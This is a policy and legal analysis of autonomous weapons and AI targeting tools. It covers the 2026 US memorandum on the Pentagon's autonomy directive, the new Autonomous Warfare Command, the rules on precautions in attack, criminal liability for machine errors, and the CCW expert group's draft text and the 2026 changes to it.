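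The memorandum gives some idea of what an update would contain. Its main aim is to speed up the adoption of AI, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The updated directive must be consistent with a policy that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. A person on the loop could meet that definition, as could someone who corrected the system only after a wrongful attack. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. The updated directive could still include the phrase, but the memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep it.

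Two other instructions could reduce automation bias. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to create a curriculum that would keep relevant staff informed about AI's capabilities and limitations, and to submit standard methods for testing AI. Both instructions apply to AI across national security, so they would cover advisory software as well as weapons. A separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, due within 90 days, could also cover tools such as Maven.

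### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots. It will build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for all the services under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026), and each service is to set up a component of it.

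Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on an internal memo of 30 November that sets the schedule for the new command. The Pentagon intends to send the president its nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at an initial level by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation.

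The approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly, while making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement mentions neither operator training nor human judgment. This is not unusual, but it leaves open who will be responsible for both.

Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies must design clear interfaces and certify operators. Other combatant commands have the narrower duty of using weapons in line with their design, testing and training. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", and the Pentagon is to discuss acquisition powers with Congress. If the command begins to buy or develop weapons itself, the directive should name it among the bodies that have the fuller set of duties, because it may otherwise be unclear whether those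 duties apply to it.

The memo told the planners to direct the services, by 4 December, on career fields for robotics. This early task might help with automation bias, because a career spent with unmanned systems would give operators time to learn where the machines fail. Hawley complained that the Army moved Patriot soldiers on before they became proficient, so the career fields would help only if the services also kept people in those jobs.

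### Keeping or changing the wording

The best argument for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is that the phrase fits very different attacks. If an officer had to check every target at the imaginary base, the base would stop only one drone in ten. A planner choosing buildings to bomb next week has time for a full check, and the same phrase can require one. Stricter wording can also fail to ensure real judgment, as the 3.5-second check at the base showed.

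The directive's defenders can add that its force comes from the duties it imposes, not from one phrase. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), the revision still did not forbid autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the experiments on identifying aircraft and headed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in January 2023, told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change" and was meant to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of the directive.

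The official's claim that the directive requires a human always in the loop is evidence that it has not yet produced that understanding. Hawley's account of "positive human control" is a more serious warning, because officials readily declared that requirement satisfied though it was also undefined. Officials could do the same with "appropriate", particularly when the Pentagon won't disclose which weapons have passed its review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons, and campaigners want it to require "meaningful human control". But "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", so changing the adjective would not by itself give a reviewer grounds to reject a weapon.

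The Pentagon could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also require each weapon's sponsor to report how long operators have to make a decision, how many planted errors they catch in trials, and how often they mistake which mode the system is in. Reviewers could then compare a proposed weapon with existing ones. Sponsors would probably object that a system may perform better or worse in trials than against a real enemy. That is true of all weapons testing, and the directive already requires realistic tests.

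CSIS argues that the Pentagon should change the directive's definition of a weapon system to include the software that links sensors to weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the definitions are out of date but wants a more modest update. The CSIS proposal would close the gap that Minab exposed. Taken literally, it could also require three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve ordinary databases and mapping tools, and the waiver for urgent need might then become routine. Applying only the interface, training and monitoring duties to targeting software would avoid that.

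Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested a different test at the September hearing. He wanted policymakers to ask not only how autonomous a system is, but also whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. These questions apply equally to a missile battery and to a program that only recommends targets, so they would not depend on what the directive counts as a weapon.

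## International humanitarian law and the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon can change its own directive but not the law on attacks. The most detailed statement of that law is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Iran signed but did not ratify it, and Israel never signed. Customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, still applies to all three. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that customary law includes the protocol's main rules on precautions in attack.

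### What attackers must do

Article 57 of the protocol makes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" responsible for proportionality and precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, refrain from attacking if that harm would be excessive, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Lawyers generally extend the duty to cancel to the crew carrying out the attack.

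Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States also reviews its weapons, but under its own rules.

Each duty relies on someone having an accurate picture, so either error can defeat it.

| Duty | How automation bias can defeat it | How mode confusion can defeat it |
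|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | A reviewer treats the software's label as the verification | An officer thinks the system is waiting for approval and postpones the check |
| Weigh the expected harm | A planner accepts the software's count of civilians nearby | A commander expects one launch, but the system is set to fire at every match |
| Take precautions | A planner accepts the recommended weapon without considering a smaller one | A crew doesn't clear the airspace because it thinks automatic fire is off |
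| Cancel when an error appears | Nobody looks for contrary evidence, so no error appears | The operator uses a control that pauses the weapon but does not cancel the attack |
| Review new weapons | Lawyers accept accuracy figures from easier conditions | Lawyers assume a person approves each shot, but one mode needs no approval |

Automation bias can also defeat a legal safeguard that depends on doubt. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a school, house or place of worship is serving a military purpose must presume that it is not. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023. An officer who trusts the software may feel no doubt, and so not apply the presumption.

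The word "feasible" leaves more room for argument. Some treaties that restrict particular weapons define feasible precautions as those practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. The lieutenant who fired on the Tornado had about a minute, so the law could not have required her to check much more. Central Command's planners, by contrast, set their own pace before the attack on Minab. The government could argue that an overwhelming first blow is a legitimate military reason for haste. The reply is that a commander can't create a shortage of time and then use it as an excuse. That reply is stronger for a fixed building, which would still have been there a day later.

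Refusing to use a machine can also breach the duty to do everything feasible. If software reliably caught errors that staff missed, and a commander had it available, refusing to use it would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The law therefore favours calibrated trust in machines over general suspicion of them.

### Whether a person must decide at the moment of firing

Article 57 does not specify who fires a weapon or when. States have long used mines, which explode without anyone watching, and many consider some mines lawful within limits. So the text alone does not settle whether a person must approve each shot.

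Governments have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chairs the treaty's expert group, asked delegations whether people could exercise judgment indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target.

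The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate in the group's final week, shows how far opinion had moved towards accepting that human control need not include the ability to intervene during an attack. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Israel said that judgment exercised through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it should count. Canada thought that control could be direct or indirect and come before or during an attack.

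The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It argued that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, and must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Bangladesh warned that "indirect" control must not become remote or procedural.

The ICRC's test gives the better answer because it fits the wording of Article 57, and because a person at the moment of firing may have only a few seconds to decide and a label to rely on. But much depends on how large a "specific attack" can be. A commander at the imaginary base who permits automatic fire can forecast what will be in the sky for ten minutes but not for the whole summer, and treating the summer as a single attack would make the test meaningless.

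If the decision comes earlier, so does the risk of automation bias. A commander may trust a test report that covered different weather or a different enemy, and nobody later in the process will have the job of correcting him.

### Criminal responsibility for a machine's mistake

A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. If an officer sincerely believed a machine that wrongly labelled civilians as a military target, he intended to attack a military target and would probably have a defence, even if he had been careless. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, so applying this to Minab is largely hypothetical.

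An earlier mistaken strike resulted from bad data and involved no AI. In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had been trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal concluded in 2000 that the aircrew were not responsible for having the wrong target. The committee also considered it inappropriate to pursue senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. A lawyer defending an officer who approved a wrong target from Maven could make much the same argument.

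The outcome is less certain for an officer who suspects an error and approves the attack anyway. In its 2003 judgment on the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence was not. The International Criminal Court has set a higher standard, requiring that a person intend a result or be virtually certain it will follow.

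A known error rate complicates this further. Suppose 10% of the names on a list are wrong and the errors are independent.

| Names approved | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

A commander who knows the error rate and orders the approval of 50 names is virtually certain that at least one is wrong, while an officer who approves one name is far from certain that the person is a civilian. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the commander is closer to criminal knowledge than the officer.

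The argument is incomplete, because commanders know that human intelligence contains errors too, and so it would make nearly everyone who runs a long campaign a criminal. The crime also concerns the intention to attack civilians, and the commander would answer that he intended to attack militants. A policy might be criminal if its error rate was high and the commander chose not to reduce it when he easily could have. No international court has yet decided such a case about AI targeting.

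Command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but if the officer's mistake gave him a defence, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. States remain responsible for wrongful attacks by their forces even without proof of an individual's intent, and military law can punish neglect of duty.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. This resembles the Army board's proposal to reprimand the Patriot tactical director, who had seconds to abort a launch he probably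 didn't know he had triggered. Requiring human approval can make the problem worse if the approver cannot check the target, because he is then the person most visibly at fault.

Operators can still be responsible. An officer who had a recent photograph and a spare hour, but checked neither the photograph nor how much time he had, deserves more blame than one who had only a database label. It is fair to judge an officer by what he could have discovered with the time and information he had. Judging him this way also leads investigators to whoever decided how much time and information to give him.

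### The draft of 18 December 2025

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on elements for a possible international instrument. The most useful published version for this subject is the group's *Rolling text* (2025). The delegations had accepted its wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

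The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. For weapons that pass this test, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take.

| Measure in the draft | Error it addresses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Omission errors, since the limits hold when nobody is watching | Most of the limits depend on a correct forecast |
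| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission limits by itself | Mode confusion | "Significantly" is undefined |
| Make timely deactivation possible, or have the weapon disable itself | Omission errors | With manual deactivation, someone must notice the problem first |
| Provide understandable interfaces | Mode confusion | No test of whether operators understand them |
| Train people in the system's capabilities and limitations | Automation bias | No standard for the training |
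| Prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" | Automation bias | No measures named |

Of the four limits, only the one on engagements caps the damage when the commander's forecast is wrong. Suppose he sends weapons to attack tanks in a five-kilometre square for two hours, expecting 20 tanks and no civilians. Then 30 farmers flee through the square, each on a tractor, and the software mistakes half of the tractors for tanks. The weapons attack 15 tractors while obeying the limits on target type, area and time. If the commander had also capped the mission at six engagements, they could hit at most six tractors, and about 2.6 on average if tanks and tractors appeared in random order. However, at least 14 tanks would survive until he looked again and permitted more attacks.

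By September 2026, the text nevertheless no longer mentioned the number of engagements. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored. The ICRC's speaker responded to the view that it was redundant by arguing that it gave concrete guidance on the scale of an operation.

The clause that bars a system from changing its own limits would have prevented the behaviour of the fictional rescue vehicle, which gave itself a longer route when it could not reach its commander. It also addresses the problem Sarter and Woods found in airliners, whose computers changed mode without pilot input. Learning during a mission is a less obvious version of the same problem, because a weapon that adjusts what it classifies as a tank has in effect changed mode without showing a new mode label.

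The draft does not specify whether deactivating a weapon must also cancel its permission to fire, as the abort control at the imaginary base had to. The CCW's rules on mines are more exact. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves, with no more than 10% failing to do so within 30 days. They must also have a backup that leaves no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. The autonomous-weapons text sets no maximum area or duration, as the ICRC's speaker acknowledged.

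The automation bias clause has two larger limitations. First, it applies only to autonomous weapons, so it would not cover Lavender or Maven, where people approve targets and the evidence of automation bias is strongest. Nobody approves each target for an autonomous weapon, so the clause would mainly concern supervisors who could stop the weapon and commanders who rely on its test results. Second, the draft uses "should" for this clause, although it uses "must" for investigating possible violations. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the Stop Killer Robots coalition, asked the group to remove a phrase presenting these measures as additional to legal obligations, because the coalition wanted them to become obligations themselves.

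Campaigners had similar concerns about reviews of new weapons. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the phrase obscured that Article 36 already obliges many states to conduct these reviews.

The draft defines autonomous weapons in nearly the usual way. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded on 4 September 2026 that the test is what a system can do, whatever its primary function. On that reading, a Patriot battery would count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew approved each shot, because it also has an automatic mode. This helps against mode confusion, since the draft's duties would not lapse whenever someone changed a setting.

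He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category from which the system chooses. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

### The September 2026 changes

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted its report early on 5 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed the text. The text is not binding.

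In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the Geneva draft. It says the adopted version omits references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrows the relevant law from international law as a whole to IHL. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the last day. The Post cited documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the talks. Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site that also relayed the story, added that the two delegations proposed changes faster than smaller ones could respond.

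Other evidence supports the outline. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters on 4 September that, according to two diplomatic sources, the United States and Russia had proposed late deletions. Austria later complained of last-minute changes by "a few delegations", without naming them. But at least one deletion came before the last day. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch announced on 3 September that he had removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", and that "should" risked diluting existing duties.

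IANS reports that the two delegations removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack, but the December draft has no such requirement. A weapon that needed a person to review each target would hardly meet the draft's own definition of an autonomous weapon. The nearest passage calls for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly about the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. IANS may be referring to that passage or to language added later.

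The loss of predictability and reliability matters most for automation bias, because people cannot judge how far to trust a weapon if the state fielding it has no duty to establish how reliable it is.

A smaller change could have a similar effect. The December draft asked states to ensure that operators and commanders understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. On 3 September, Robert in den Bosch changed this to require only that they *can* be understood, because understanding is difficult to ensure. Patriot in 2003 would have met the new requirement but not the old one, because tests had revealed its fault but nobody had told the crews.

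The group also appears to have dropped the limit on systems changing their own missions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, France listed it among the elements missing from the adopted report, along with reviews of modified weapons, details of testing, and the practical side of accountability. If France is right, the group removed one of its main protections against mode confusion.

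It is unclear from the published reactions whether the automation bias clause survived. It was probably still there in the last two days, since Armenia welcomed the 3 September draft's safeguards on reliability and bias, and another delegation supported its provisions on automation bias in an undated United Nations transcript from the final session. Neither Human Rights Watch nor France named the clause among the losses, but this is only weak evidence that it survived, because neither list claims to be complete and the reliability language that Armenia praised was removed. The adopted report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, would settle the question.

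The group also changed the word order of the key phrase, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel had argued that the old order suggested continuous human control over the weapon. Britain supported the change because it considers human mechanisms only part of the controls that compliance may require. Portugal thought control must be inherently human. The new order makes it easier to count a technical limit, such as a fixed boundary, as control.

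### Two more years of talks

States then had to decide at the CCW's review conference in November what to do with the report. Their positions at the preparatory meeting differed widely.

| State | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| United States | Several more years of expert work, more sessions, and voluntary exchanges of practice |
| Russia | More discussion, no new restrictions, and freedom for each state to choose its methods of control |
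| India | More deliberation, with exchanges on how states apply the agreed elements |
| France | Preferably a mandate to negotiate, but readiness to compromise |
| Switzerland | Negotiation of a binding instrument, possibly with non-binding parts |
| Austria, South Africa | A mandate to negotiate |

Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, had already stated on the record that the text created no new legal standard and should not lead to a binding treaty. The United States objects partly to the wording, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, published at West Point, describes consistent US opposition to fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". The United States and Russia also argue that existing law is sufficient, according to Al-Monitor (2026), while supporters of a treaty see gaps in accountability. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that nobody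 can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it.

The ICRC wants rules that go beyond existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the legal status of other objects can change quickly. For example, a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then but protected by the afternoon.

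This restriction would protect strongly against automation bias. A missile launcher stays a military object however long ago the commander made his decision, so his judgment is less likely to become wrong over time. The restriction would not help if the software mistook a tractor for a tank, or if its database mislabeled a building.

By September, 76 states supported negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 made up about 55% of the parties, but the convention generally works by consensus, so a majority could not impose a treaty on the rest.

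The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. According to A News, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

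Supporters of a treaty gained a group tasked with producing an instrument, and opponents kept the right to insist that it be non-binding. The American and Indian proposals to exchange practice could help fill the gaps on automation bias and mode confusion. States might be more willing to start by sharing how often their crews caught planted errors or misjudged a weapon's mode than by accepting limits. Results from several armed forces would give the group a basis for writing numbers into the text, as earlier negotiators did for mines.
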